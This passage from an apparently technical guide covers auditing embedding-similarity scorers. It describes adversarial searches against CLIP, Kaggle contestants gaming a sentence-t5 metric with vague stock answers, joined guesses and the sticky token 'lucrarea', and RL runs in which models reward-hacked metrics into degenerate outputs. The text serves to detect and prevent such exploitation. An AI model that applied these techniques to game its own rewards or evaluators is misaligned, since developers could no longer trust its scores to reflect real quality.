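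*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), which studies models that embed images and texts together, found that adding "not" to a text moves its vector by 31 percent of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. The vector therefore contains information about the negation, but that information hardly affects the cosine. If the vectors with and without "not" both have length one, a move of 0.31 leaves a cosine between them of 1 − 0.31²/2, or 0.95.

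An auditor can run the probe on about fifty good outputs from the planned task, damaging each in several ways: a reversed claim, a swapped name, a changed number, a missing final step, two steps in the wrong order. For each kind of damage, the auditor should report the average fall in score alongside the fall caused by an ordinary paraphrase. It is a warning sign if any kind lowers the score less than a paraphrase does. The test set should come from the task itself and ideally include text by a second author. When Frias replaced the audited system's encoder with the one that had done best in the matched test, the check still performed at chance on text from a separate authoring session.

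### Edits that should leave the score alone

If an edit leaves true quality unchanged, any change in the score is a change in scorer error. We can therefore estimate the size of the error directly, without grading true quality, by comparing an output's scores before and after rewording it, turning a paragraph into a list, changing capital letters or adding a line break.

Suppose five equally good versions of one answer score 0.76, 0.78, 0.81, 0.84 and 0.86. The squared deviations from their mean of 0.81 add up to 0.0068, and dividing by four gives a variance of 0.0017, or a standard deviation of 0.041. In practice, a developer would repeat this for fifty or more outputs and average the variances. If the errors are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.041, picking the best of 100 wordings raises the score by about 2.51 × 0.041 = 0.10 with no gain in quality. A later rise of 0.10 could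 therefore come from the choice of wording alone.

We can use the same number to estimate how much of the variation in scores between drafts is noise. If the scores for one prompt's drafts have a standard deviation of 0.06, their variance is 0.0036. Wording then accounts for 0.0017/0.0036, or 47 percent, of the variance, provided that wording errors are independent of quality. Nearly half of any gain from selection would be error. The scores of the faithful rewrites in Frias's audit covered a range of 0.12, so the spread in this example is realistic.

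This estimate is usually too low, because it misses any error that all versions share, such as a high score for every wording of the sentence that reverses who paid whom. It can also be too high if the paraphrases change the meaning. This is a real risk when a language model writes them, so a person should check a sample.

Many recent embedding models also take a short instruction, such as "retrieve passages that answer the question", and its wording affects the vectors. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six models on 11 datasets, with about 40 sensible instructions per task. The standard deviation of the benchmark score was typically 2 to 6 percent of its mean, but it reached 30 to 45 percent for some combinations of model and task. Most models' published scores were above their median score across the instructions. Choosing the best instructions for one model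 and the worst for the others could put any of the six in first place.

These figures describe whole benchmarks, so they can't replace the estimate for single outputs. They do show that the instruction is part of the scorer, so it should be set before the run and kept the same for the audit. They also show that a leaderboard is a weak basis for choosing a scorer.

### Attacking the scorer on purpose

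The probes so far find only weaknesses that somebody thought to test. A deliberate attack uses a search to look for others. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that CLIP would match with the titles of ten famous paintings at once. They computed each candidate image's cosine with all ten titles and tried to raise the lowest. Raising the average instead could have produced an image that matched a few titles very well and the rest poorly.

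They used three kinds of search. The first started from a random image and followed the gradient for 1,000 steps. The second also followed the gradient, but it started from an existing picture and could change each pixel only slightly. The third was an evolutionary algorithm that used only the images' scores, without access to the model's weights. It generated about 31 images per round for 18,000 rounds.

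| Image | Cosine with the ten titles |
|---|---|
| Each real painting, with its own title | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Gradient search from a random image | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Gradient search from an existing picture | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Evolutionary search | 0.32 to 0.38 |

The winning image is unrecognisable to a person, yet it scored higher than each of the ten paintings, including the Mona Lisa, on that painting's own title. The weakness also extended beyond the targeted texts. Freiberger and colleagues optimised another image for 25 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It outscored 99.9 percent of the real photographs in those categories and, on average, 87 percent of those in 975 categories that the search had not used.

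The proposed explanation is the modality gap. CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions, so even a well-matched picture and caption reach a cosine of only about 0.3. Real pictures stay in the image region, so an artificial image whose vector leaves that region towards the texts can be closer to many captions than any real picture is. This fits well with the observation that the image made from an existing picture still looked like that picture, although the cosine between their vectors was only 0.29.

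Freiberger and colleagues tested the explanation by shifting all image and text vectors towards each other, which halved the distance between the centres of the two groups. The image that had beaten 99.9 percent of real photographs now beat 3.2 percent. This drop alone is weak evidence, since many changes to a model would spoil an attack designed for the old version. A new attack on the shifted model is a fairer test, and the image it produced still beat 63 percent. The gap therefore seems to explain only part of the weakness.

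A scorer that compares texts with texts has no modality gap in this sense, but two kinds of text can be separated in a similar way. Li and colleagues found that questions form their own region, away from the documents that answer them. They built vectors from unrelated questions and inserted them into a database, and these vectors took over many of the search results on 10 of 14 datasets. On the other four, the questions and documents had similar vectors. If a reward compares short answers with long references, the distance between the average vectors of the two groups is worth checking.

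Greedy search can attack a text scorer with little compute, and contestants in a 2024 Kaggle competition used it to build a high-scoring string. The tester splits the references into two halves, starts from a stock phrase, and tries replacing or adding one token at a time, keeping each change that raises the average score on the first half. The tester then reads the result and scores it on the second half, which the search never used. If a reader would call the text worthless but it scores above the median genuine output on that half, the scorer is unsafe for strong optimisation. A hundred references may be enough to find such a weakness, as they were for Zhang and colleagues.

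A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. On the same model and ten titles, evolutionary search reached 0.33 for most titles while gradient search reached 0.54, so an auditor who had tried only evolutionary search would have badly underestimated the error. The attack should search at least as hard as the planned optimisation run will, and should use gradients wherever the weights are available.

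### Whether newer models resist better

Freiberger and colleagues also attacked BLIP and SigLIP, two later models of the same type as CLIP, and their fooling images again clearly outscored real photographs. Evidence on models from 2025 and 2026 is patchier, and little of it suggests that newer models are more resistant.

*GICDM* found hubness in every image model it tested, including the recent DINOv3. The older DINOv2 was the least affected, perhaps because its vectors have 1,024 dimensions and DINOv3's have 4,096. Li and colleagues tested vectors from a text model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, released in 2024. They added a small number of artificial vectors at the cluster centres, and these took 71 percent of the top-ten places in searches. Because they inserted the vectors directly, it remains open whether any actual text would produce them.

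*The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested how well two models handle negation: CLAP, an established model for matching sounds with descriptions, and the newer WAVE-7B. Both placed a description that excluded a sound at least as close to the description that included it as to a paraphrase with the same meaning. Both also gave higher scores to recordings that contained the excluded sound, and WAVE-7B did worse than CLAP on several measures. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same failure for image search with CLIP models. For text, *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) chose a medical version of EmbeddingGemma to measure similarity, but warns that "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" may still score as similar and recommends separate rules for such cases.

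Training aimed at a known weakness may matter more than a model's age. In Frias's results, encoders of broadly the same generation ranged from chance to 90 percent on matched reversals. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes text encoders on sets of sentences, written by a language model, that differ in negation or in how certain they sound. But the encoder of Huang and colleagues had also trained on spoiled pairs and still scored them too high, so a model with such training needs the same audit. None of these studies combined matched edits with a deliberate attack on one of the largest text embedding models of 2025 or 2026.

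## A worked case: the 2024 Kaggle contest on recovering prompts

Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, ran one in early 2024 in which a text embedding model was the only scorer. More than 2,000 teams took part, and each could submit several entries a day and see their scores. That is strong optimisation pressure, even without a search program. Several contestants later published their methods and scores, so we can trace what made the scores rise.

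### The task and the score

The organisers had Gemma, a family of open Google models, rewrite about 1,300 texts, each according to an instruction. A contestant's program received the original and the rewritten text and had to guess the instruction. payanotty (2024) complains in *LLM_Prompt_Recovery* that the organisers released only one example, in which the instruction was to turn a description of the contest into a sea shanty. Contestants had to make up the rest of their training data.

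An encoder called sentence-t5-base embedded the guess and the true instruction, and the score for that item was

score = cos(guess, true instruction)³

A team's result was its average score over all items. According to the rules, which a contestant called ironbar reproduces in *Business Understanding*, the cube is meant to reduce the generous scores that wrong answers get from embedding vectors.

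Yüksel's *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces* lists the scores of several guesses for the instruction "Convert this text into a sea shanty". These scores appear to be cosines that were already cubed, so the middle column below shows their cube roots.

| Guess | Cosine | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Transform this text into a sea shanty. | 0.990 | 0.971 |
| Convert this text into a shanty. | 0.966 | 0.901 |
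| Convert this text into a song. | 0.861 | 0.638 |
| Make this text better. | 0.853 | 0.621 |
| Convert this text into song lyrics. | 0.848 | 0.609 |
| Improve this text. | 0.846 | 0.604 |
| Convert this text into rap format. | 0.840 | 0.593 |

Cubing increases the penalty for near misses. Changing "shanty" to "song" lowers the cosine by 0.105 but the score by 0.263. Cubing can't change the order of two guesses for the same item, though, and the order here is already wrong before cubing. "Song lyrics" scores slightly lower than "Make this text better", even though a sea shanty is a song and "Make this text better" would fit almost any item in the contest.

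### One sentence for every item

In one of ironbar's early entries, the answer to every item was "Improve the text to this." It scored 0.60. Another entry returned the original text, which isn't an instruction, and still scored 0.38.

On 4 April, according to ironbar's diary entry *Iteration 9. Mean prompt optimization* (2024), somebody shared a better sentence. It began "Please improve this text using the writing style" and went on to ask for the same meaning in a different tone. ironbar's *Solution Summary* gives its score as 0.63 when submitted for every item, regardless of the item's text. A language model that ironbar had fine-tuned for the task, on examples made with GPT-4, scored 0.62 with a single guess per item. *Iteration 7. Pause and analysis* (2024) puts the uncertainty of these scores at around 0.02, so the two entries were tied.

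A score of 0.63 was also enough for a respectable place. CLIST's *Standings LLM Prompt Recovery* (2024) lists one team with 0.63 in 468th place and another with 0.61 in 1,332nd.

Yüksel found such sentences by ranking candidates by their average similarity to a varied pool of instructions, as in an audit for central outputs. Vague requests ranked highest. Cubing the cosines works against safe, middling answers. In *Iteration 6. Few shot prompt engineering* (2024), ironbar compares two programs with the same average cosine over two items. One gets 0.5 on both, and the other gets 1 and 0. After cubing, the first averages 0.125 and the second 0.5. The vague sentence still did well because its cosines were high on almost every item.

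The fixed answer's score is partly deserved because, as ironbar points out, several instructions can lead to the same rewritten text, so "improve this text" may be partly right. But the score isn't evidence of an ability to recover instructions, since the answer never changes. The scorer also seemed insensitive to greater ability. When ironbar replaced Mistral 7B in a public entry with Mixtral, a larger model with much better benchmark results, the score stayed at 0.62.

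### Joining several guesses

The next gain came from submitting several guesses as a single answer. In *Iteration 10. Fine-tune on high quality data* (2024), ironbar had a model make several guesses per item and joined them end to end. The scores of three versions of the fine-tuned model rose from 0.59 to 0.61, from 0.62 to 0.64 and from 0.61 to 0.62, although some contestants had argued on the forum that long answers would lower the similarity. Adding the shared vague sentence to the guesses brought the score to 0.66.

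payanotty offers an explanation, explicitly as a guess. Since sentence-t5-base uses mean pooling, the vector of two joined texts should be roughly the average of their separate vectors. Let a and b be the vectors of two guesses and r that of the true instruction, all of length one. The average of a and b then has the similarity

cos((a + b)/2, r) = (a · r + b · r) / |a + b|

Suppose each guess has a cosine of 0.86 with the true instruction and the two guesses have a cosine of 0.86 with each other. The length of a + b is √(2 + 2 × 0.86), or 1.93, so the joined answer has a cosine of 1.72/1.93 = 0.89 with the true instruction. It scores 0.71, while either guess alone would score 0.64. The score rises because the two vectors differ from r in different directions, and averaging cancels part of each difference. The real gains were smaller, which would make sense if a model's guesses for one item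 are more alike than this. As payanotty notes, the average also only approximates the joined answer's vector, because tokens in the same text influence each other's vectors inside the network.

Averaging several forecasts of a number is sound, and the joined answers benefit from the same arithmetic. But an answer made of four different instructions is not a better guess at a single instruction, and a person grading it would probably give it less credit than the best of the four alone.

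Other teams exploited the same weakness. *LLM Prompt Recovery 银牌方案总结* (Roschild.Rui, 2024), a Chinese account of a silver-medal entry, describes joining the outputs of three models, which scored 0.64 to 0.65 separately and 0.66 together. Removing the full stop at the end of a model's guess before joining added about 0.01 without changing the meaning. *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition* reports a final score of 0.657 for a team that appended generic prompts to its model's guesses, openly in order to game the metric.

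### Searching for a string

All these answers were still more or less English. Yüksel wrote a greedy search to test whether they had to be. It builds a string of ten tokens from left to right. At each position it tries every ordinary token in the vocabulary and keeps the one that gives the highest average score over a pool of instructions. After the tenth position, it makes a second pass over all ten. The vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so the two passes score about 640,000 strings.

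The result was "Text this PieceICWLISHTION aslucrarea". According to Yüksel, it scored higher on average than any natural-language prompt. More elaborate searches, such as a genetic algorithm, raised the score slightly further. Yüksel combined these findings with a fine-tuned model and came 11th.

Another team relied on search alone. *Prompt Recovery Challenge* describes how the team first built a stand-in for the hidden instructions. A crude text generator, which picks each word based on the one before, produced about 10,000 candidates a minute. The team kept the 0.5 percent whose similarities to sentences with known contest scores suggested that they resembled the hidden instructions. ChatGPT then turned these into readable instructions.

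The team ran a genetic search against this collection. Each round kept two to five parent strings and made about 600 mutated copies of each. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but levelled off once the strings reached 50 or 60 words. Shortening a string and letting it grow again allowed the search to make further progress. The team used only common whole words to save time, and believes the full vocabulary would have given an even better string.

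The team also tried to vary its answer by item. It sorted its instructions into 13 topics and evolved a separate string for each, which scored 1 to 8 percent better on its own topic and 1 to 8 percent worse on the others. To use these strings, a program had to identify each item's topic from the two texts. It was right about 40 percent of the time, but the team needed 60 percent before the scores improved meaningfully, so it submitted the same string for every item. That string finished 13th out of 2,175 teams without using the texts, though most of the lower-ranked teams presumably did use them.

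### The winner's string

The winning team also used a model to guess the instruction, but appended a fixed string to every guess. The string, reproduced in payanotty's slides, consists of English fragments, including "something Think A Human", followed by "lucrarea" (Romanian for "the work") repeated several times without spaces. In their own description, the winners told other contestants that adding the string to their predictions would raise their scores by up to 0.05. That is more than ironbar gained from fine-tuning on better data, which raised the best score from 0.60 to 0.62. The silver-medal team that scored 0.657 reports finishing 0.059 behind the top team, so the winners must have scored about 0.716.

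payanotty also reports how the winner arrived at this word. The encoder's tokeniser has an end-of-sequence token, a special marker for the end of a text. In the PyTorch version of sentence-t5, adding several of these markers to a guess raises its cosine similarity. The contest, however, computed its scores with a TensorFlow version that did not treat the marker as special, so typing it into an answer didn't have this effect. The winner therefore searched exhaustively for ordinary text whose embedding was close to that of the marker, and found "lucrarea".

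The weakness underlying this exploit is in the encoder rather than in one piece of software. Yüksel's greedy search excluded special tokens and also ended up with "lucrarea" in its string. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed up the contest with a systematic study, *Sticking to the Mean*. They took pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and repeatedly added a token to one sentence in each pair. In sentence-t5-base, adding "and" changed the similarities only a little, while adding "lucrarea" pulled them towards about 0.8, which is also the average cosine between the tokens in this encoder's vocabulary. The team calls such tokens sticky and found 868 of them in 40 embedding models, with no consistent relation to model size. The end-of-sequence token is also sticky in sentence-t5-base.

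A sticky token receives an unusually large share of attention (the weights that determine how much each token contributes to the others' vectors), so it can outweigh the rest of the text. When Chen and colleagues added sticky tokens to a medical search collection, up to a tenth of each text's length, the retrieval score of sentence-t5-base fell from 28.6 to 13.7. Adding the same number of ordinary tokens left it at 28.5. They conjecture that the cause is anisotropy, meaning that most of the encoder's vectors share a direction, and that a sticky token may pull any text towards that direction.

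Stickiness doesn't fully explain the winner's gain. A pull towards 0.8 raises low similarities and lowers high ones, and a cosine of 0.8 gives a score of only 0.51 after cubing, less than the vague sentence already had. But Chen and colleagues measured the pull on varied Wikipedia sentences, while the contest's references were all instructions for rewriting a text and were probably much closer together. Pulling a guess towards their common centre could therefore raise its score well above 0.51. The English fragments in the string may have helped move it there, though none of the published accounts includes a test of this.

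### The private test set

The organisers confirmed to contestants that they had split the hidden items at random. One part produced the public scores during the contest, and the other counted only at the end. This split guards against overfitting to the public items.

The team with the evolved string had reason to worry about overfitting, because it had used known contest scores to select the data for its search. On the private set, its score dropped by about half a percentage point and it slipped from 12th to 13th place. The team concluded that such a small drop was within the natural variation between datasets, and took it as evidence that its submissions "were not highly overfit".

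This is right about the items, since the string worked about as well on instructions that had played no part in the public scores. But sentence-t5-base graded both sets, so the private score could not reveal overfitting to the scorer. The drop would have been just as small even if the whole gain from the search had come from the scorer's errors. ironbar's joined guesses with the vague sentence scored slightly higher on the private set (0.67) than on the public set (0.66).

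Testing on new items did expose a different problem in ironbar's work. One change to the training method raised the fine-tuned model's score on ironbar's own validation data from 0.81 to 0.82, but the public score stayed at 0.61. The hidden instructions were evidently harder than ironbar's own or of another kind, which only a test on them could reveal. The evolved string had no such gap between its scores on ironbar's data and on the hidden data.

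Reading the string would have been enough to reject it. Yüksel proposes automating part of that check with a classifier that tests whether an answer is valid English. This would have caught "lucrarea", at least until somebody searched for strings that also passed the classifier, but it would have missed the vague sentence that scored 0.63. A control scorer, a second scorer that contestants could not optimise against, might have caught both if it did not share the first one's weaknesses. Chen and colleagues found that "lucrarea" is also sticky in two other T5-based encoders, gtr-t5-base and instructor-base, so a control scorer from that family could easily have given the winner's string a high score.

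## Signs of noise-fitting during a training run

Anyone who read the winning string in the Kaggle contest could tell that it wasn't an instruction. But in a training run, thousands of outputs change gradually, so a developer needs logs that show when to pause and read them. Five logs are easy to keep: several metrics that the run doesn't optimise, the number of distinct outputs, their length and repetitiveness, the distance from the starting model, and a sample of the highest-scoring outputs.

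### A translation run that collapsed

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models on each of six automatic metrics in turn and tracked the other five. BLEU counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference. BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual tokens. BARTScore is the log-probability a language model assigns to a text. BLEURT, COMET and UniTE are networks trained on human ratings to predict translation quality.

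Each translation model first learned from ordinary sentence pairs. In a short second phase, it generated 12 translations per source sentence, the metric scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more probable. The table shows the percentage changes for English to German at the step where the optimised metric peaked. The version of UniTE shown here compares the translation only with the reference.

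| Optimised metric | Its own change | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +4.6 |
| COMET | +13 | −15 | −3 | +2 | +13 |
| UniTE | +19 | −32 | −12 | −0.4 | +3 |
| BLEURT | +15 | −100 | −107 | +15 | −435 |
| BARTScore | +92 | −100 | −177 | −80 | −574 |

In the BLEURT run, BLEU fell to zero, so the translations shared almost no phrases with the references. The COMET score fell by 435 percent, which is possible because COMET scores can be negative. Judged by reward alone, however, the run was about as successful as the COMET run.

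The damage depended on the target language. Optimising BLEURT also raised COMET and UniTE scores in all three language pairs where the models translated into English, but the other metrics fell sharply when they translated out of English. A developer who trains on many languages should therefore log the metrics for each language separately, because an average could hide a collapse in one of them.

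The BLEURT-optimised model produced the same German sentence 689 times on the test set. The sentence praises a hotel's location and its helpful staff. A variant that differs only in one capital letter appeared another 386 times, so the two account for more than a third of the 3,003 translations. The sentence is the counterpart of a hub because it scores well against any reference. BLEURT gives it 0.87 when the reference is "123" and 0.90 when the reference is the single letter "a".

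A simple log would have caught this. Let p_i be the share of all outputs that are identical to output i. The entropy of the outputs is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

If all 3,003 outputs differ, the entropy H is log₂ 3,003, or 11.55, which is also the value for the reference translations. The BLEURT-optimised model's entropy was 6.58, the same as if it had produced only about 96 (2^6.58) different outputs, all equally often, for the whole test set.

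Counting exact duplicates isn't always enough. The German-to-English model trained on BARTScore often repeated "Mallorca!" many times in an output. Its two most common outputs, which appeared 141 and 137 times, differ only in the number of repeats, so an exact count treats them as different. In another BARTScore run, the team found suffixes that could follow a correct translation without lowering its score. Outputs that share such a suffix can all be distinct, so the log should also include counts of repeated openings and endings.

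### Why BLEURT failed and other metrics held up

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel sentence to the translation data. The English–German training pairs include many similar sentences from hotel reviews, such as "The room was clean and comfortable", so the model could easily produce one whatever the source text was. This mattered because training can only reinforce outputs the model produces.

BLEURT also had to score the sentence highly. The team suggests that this error comes from the same kind of data, since BLEURT's training examples come from translation corpora. Its developers added many synthetic examples, which may have amplified the noise. The explanation for BLEURT is conjecture, because nobody retrained it without the reviews to see whether the error disappeared. For BARTScore, the team blames the design, because a metric based on a language model's probabilities tends to favour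 text that is easy to generate, such as endless repetition.

BERTScore matches each token of the translation with the most similar token of the reference, does the same in the other direction, and combines the two averages. A stock sentence about a hotel has few good matches in a news report about an election, so it can't score well against every reference. Yan and colleagues think this kind of word-level information protects against collapse. There was also little to gain from optimising BERTScore, since the run peaked after 100 steps with an improvement of 0.7 percent.

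It is harder to explain why COMET didn't collapse. Like BLEURT, it was trained on human ratings and gives one score to a whole sentence. It also takes the source text as input, which might help it detect a translation unrelated to the source. But UniTE didn't collapse either, even in the version without the source, so access to the source can't be the whole explanation. COMET and UniTE both build on the pre-trained model XLM-RoBERTa, while BLEURT builds on BERT, and their training data differ too. The team says only that COMET and UniTE may be more robust. The search, with 12 candidates per sentence, may also have missed their weak points. Adding either BERTScore or COMET to the BLEURT reward prevented the collapse, so a metric doesn't have to match words to help.

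### Captions and images trained on CLIP scores

*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) trained a captioning model using the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and its caption as the reward. In a second version, the researchers fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder to recognise scrambled captions and added a reward for grammar. The table compares both versions with a model trained only to imitate human captions. CIDEr is another measure of overlap with reference captions.

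| Measure | Imitation only | CLIP reward | CLIP and grammar reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 0.758 | 0.860 | 0.793 |
| BLEU | 32.5 | 6.2 | 16.9 |
| CIDEr | 110.3 | 11.2 | 71.0 |
| Right image ranked first (%) | 21.8 | 42.5 | 35.8 |
| Background words mentioned (%) | 11.6 | 20.8 | 21.8 |

Under the plain CLIP reward, captions ended in phrases such as "motion stance ear stance". The grammar reward restored 60 of the 99 lost CIDEr points, which suggests that most of the drop came from broken language. Some of the remaining drop came from captions that included valid details missing from the references, such as a restaurant's blue sign. Human raters preferred the grammar version to the imitation-only model by 49 to 42 percent, but they didn't rate captions from the plain CLIP reward.

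The last two rows both have weaknesses as independent evidence of better captions. The image search used CLIP, so it may share the reward's errors. Adding words to a caption can't lower its count of background words, and the published examples of plain CLIP captions are about 20 words long, compared with about 10 for ordinary captions.

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator on an aesthetic score. A linear formula fitted to 176,000 human ratings computes the score from an image's CLIP vector. During training, the generator's pictures of animals changed from realistic images to artistic drawings. This change may reflect the raters' taste rather than a scorer error, since the highest-rated images in the ratings data were mostly artwork, but it would be an error for a user who wanted a photograph.

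In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026; a different Yan) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods and compared the results once each had raised the aesthetic score from 5.5 to about 6.0. They computed 12 metrics that the training hadn't optimised, ten of which also had a value for the starting model. All ten got worse with the method of Black and colleagues, including three predictors of human preference and several measures of variety, while six of the ten improved with the new method that the paper proposes. Such comparisons usually favour the team's own method, as this one does, but it shows that models with about the same aesthetic score can differ in whether other metrics improved or got worse.

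### Rewards for being different

A fall in variety across prompts is a much stronger sign of noise-fitting than a fall within one prompt, because reinforcement learning often narrows the range of answers to a single prompt even when the reward is sound. A model that always recommends the same city to travellers may have settled on a good answer, but one that gives the same translation for hundreds of different sentences is ignoring its input.

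Some developers counter the narrowing by rewarding diversity, often measured as the distance between the embeddings of several answers to one prompt. An optimiser can exploit this measure too. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tried the average distance between pairs of answers as a reward for city recommendations, and two major cities came to dominate the answers.

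For example, suppose the recommendations for two particular cities have a cosine of 0.4, and those for any other two cities have a cosine of 0.7. If distance is one minus the cosine, the distances are 0.6 and 0.3. Four answers split evenly between the two distant cities form six pairs, four at distance 0.6 and two at distance 0, so the average distance is 0.40. Four different cities that include these two form one pair at 0.6 and five at 0.3, so the average is 0.35. Repeating two cities therefore earns a higher reward than naming four.

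Chen and colleagues replaced the average with the determinant of the matrix of similarities between the answers, which measures the volume their vectors span. The determinant is zero if two vectors are identical, and using it led to a wider range of cities. But on maths problems with a reward for correct final answers, the model learned to give the correct answer first and then add random or irrelevant text, which moved the embeddings apart. This would not have shown up in a log of accuracy because the answers were right. The team switched to a reward model that grades the whole response.

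*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a similar reward for a language model that answers each prompt in six numbered roles. An answer earns more the further its embedding is from the nearest of the other five:

d = the smallest value of (1 − cos)/2 over the other answers

The embeddings come from MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, and only answers that score high enough on a separate reward model receive this bonus. The model trained for diversity alone, without the quality reward, had the highest diversity of any variant tested. Without the role prompts, its accuracy was the lowest of any variant, and with them it collapsed completely. In some runs, the model also mixed languages, as the Tibetan translation model did, unless a separate penalty discouraged it.

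Compared with the starting models, the full method raised the average embedding distance between answers in 15 of 16 cases, but it raised quality in only eight. When one of the models could reason before answering, the distance on one set of open-ended prompts rose from 0.136 to 0.909. The distance appears to be one minus the cosine, so by the end answers to the same prompt had an average cosine of only about 0.09. On a separate test of novelty, the distance rose from 0.258 to 0.800 while quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Without reasoning, the distance on that test rose only to 0.470, and quality improved from 4.58 to 5.47. Such a large gain in distance is a reason to read the answers, because they may no longer address the prompt.

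### Length and repetition

Longer outputs give an optimiser more room to add whatever raises the score. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two responses and explain which was better. Part of the reward measured how closely the explanation matched a human critique. A language model (gpt-5-mini), rather than an embedding, measured this similarity by picking out and comparing the main points.

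The first reward was recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. Extra points can't lower recall, so the model learned to produce far too many. The training reward rose while benchmark performance fell.

The team then used F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match a human one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In long runs, the model began to repeat points. Suppose the human made two points and the model makes four, one of which matches. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33, below the 0.5 needed to earn the bonus. If the model states the matching point five times and gpt-5-mini counts every repeat, precision rises to 5/8 and F1 to 0.56, so the explanation earns the bonus without containing anything new.

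In these runs, the problem showed up in the logs as excessively long responses and as a rise in the similarity part of the reward while the part for choosing the right response fell. When a reward has several parts, a developer should plot each one, since the total can keep rising while the part that matters declines.

Researchers often add a length penalty when responses grow longer, but this can limit the growth without fixing the underlying problem. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), rewarding diversity in all answers, right or wrong, made responses grow rapidly and test accuracy fall. A length penalty limited the growth, but accuracy remained poor. Once length is part of the reward, normal response length is only weak evidence that a run is healthy.

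Repetition within a text can also be a weak signal. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that a language model's repetition score rose from 11.5 to 13.6 after training with a language model as judge. The rise is modest, yet stories from models trained this way contained stray symbols mid-sentence, which a reader would notice at once but a measure of repeated phrases wouldn't detect.

### Distance from the starting model

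A developer can estimate the KL divergence K between the current model and the starting model from the outputs that training already produces:

K ≈ the average of log p_now(y) − log p_start(y)

Here p_now(y) and p_start(y) are the probabilities of an output y under the current and starting models, and the average is over outputs sampled from the current model. If every sampled output is e² (about 7.4) times as probable as it was at the start, K is 2.

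As the outputs move, covariate shift can make the fixed scorer less reliable, which *HPSv3++* (2026) names as a cause of reward hacking in image generators. A large move is therefore a reason to check the scorer again on current outputs, but it doesn't prove hacking, because a model's outputs also have to change for it to improve.

Distance is most informative when compared with the gain in score. *Explore or Converge?* reports FID, a measure of the distance between two sets of images, for its image experiments. It gives no FID for the starting model, so FID was probably measured against that model's images. Among methods with nearly the same aesthetic score, FID ranged from 49 to 101. The two methods with the highest FID were the only ones that did not rank first or second on any of the other metrics.

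The number of training steps before the score peaks is a rougher sign. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, BLEURT peaked after 100 to 550 steps when the models translated into English, and the other metrics held up. When the models translated out of English, BLEURT kept rising for 1,400 to 5,750 steps, and the other metrics fell. COMET and UniTE always peaked within 800 steps. If the score keeps rising long after the other metrics have levelled off, the optimiser may have found an error that it can keep exploiting. But the BARTScore run from Finnish to English peaked after only 550 steps and still did damage, so an early peak doesn't guarantee that a run went well.

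### Reading the highest-scoring outputs

A person who inspects the outputs can find errors that no metric was designed to measure. Black and colleagues also trained their image generator to match prompts such as "six turtles". LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each image, and BERTScore compared the description with the prompt. The generator learned to add text resembling the requested number to the image. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". The embedding comparison worked correctly, since the description it received contained the number in the prompt. LLaVA's description was wrong, which a person could see by glancing at the image.

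The sample should consist mainly of the highest-scoring outputs, because selection concentrates the scorer's errors there. A few random outputs help show how far a pattern has spread. Comparing each output with the starting model's answer to the same prompt is also useful, as is reading the cases where the score rose most while another metric fell.

A reader can use results for single prompts to decide where to start looking. In another experiment, Black and colleagues trained on four prompts with a reward model called ImageReward and used the aesthetic score as a check. Within 25,000 scored images, the aesthetic score fell for "four wolves in the park", which they took as a sign of over-optimisation. They saw no such sign for the other three prompts.

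The team had no automatic rule for when to stop. For each method, they judged when the images began to deteriorate and took their examples from the last version saved before then. This is a reasonable use of human judgement, but it means the published examples look better than images from the end of the run would.

### When the other metrics share the flaw

Another metric can fall for a good reason, as the captions with extra details show. In the COMET run, BLEU fell by 15 percent while UniTE rose by 11 percent. Yan and colleagues suggest that the translations became closer in meaning to the references but used different words, which would lower BLEU without making the translations worse.

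Another possible explanation is that COMET and UniTE share some of the errors of their common base model. The team found that metrics with the same base model tended to move together: COMET with UniTE, and BLEURT with BERTScore. A shared base model doesn't always hide a flaw, since BERTScore fell steeply in the collapsed BLEURT run. But a rise in UniTE is weaker evidence that COMET's gains are real than a rise in an unrelated metric would be.

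Sometimes a metric overlaps more directly with the reward. The captioning study also reports RefCLIP-S, which averages the CLIP score, the reward itself, with a measure of similarity to the reference captions. RefCLIP-S rose from 1.12 to 1.17 while BLEU fell from 32.5 to 6.2. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, all three measures of diversity rely on embeddings, as the reward does. Chen and colleagues instead measured diversity by counting distinct and shared phrases and by having a language model judge it, so an error in the reward's encoder is less likely to have inflated their results.

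Comparing metrics can expose a flaw only if at least one of them doesn't have it. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study. If all six metrics had rewarded the hotel sentence, every curve would have risen together.

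## Re-scoring the outputs with independent control models

To estimate how much of a gain in score comes from scorer error, which logs don't measure, a developer can score the same outputs again with a control scorer that plays no part in the optimisation. The control gap is the gain on the optimised scorer minus the gain on the control, with both measured on the same scale. If the two scorers' errors are unrelated, the control's score should rise only as much as true quality does, so the gap measures the error that the optimisation exploited.

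### Running the test

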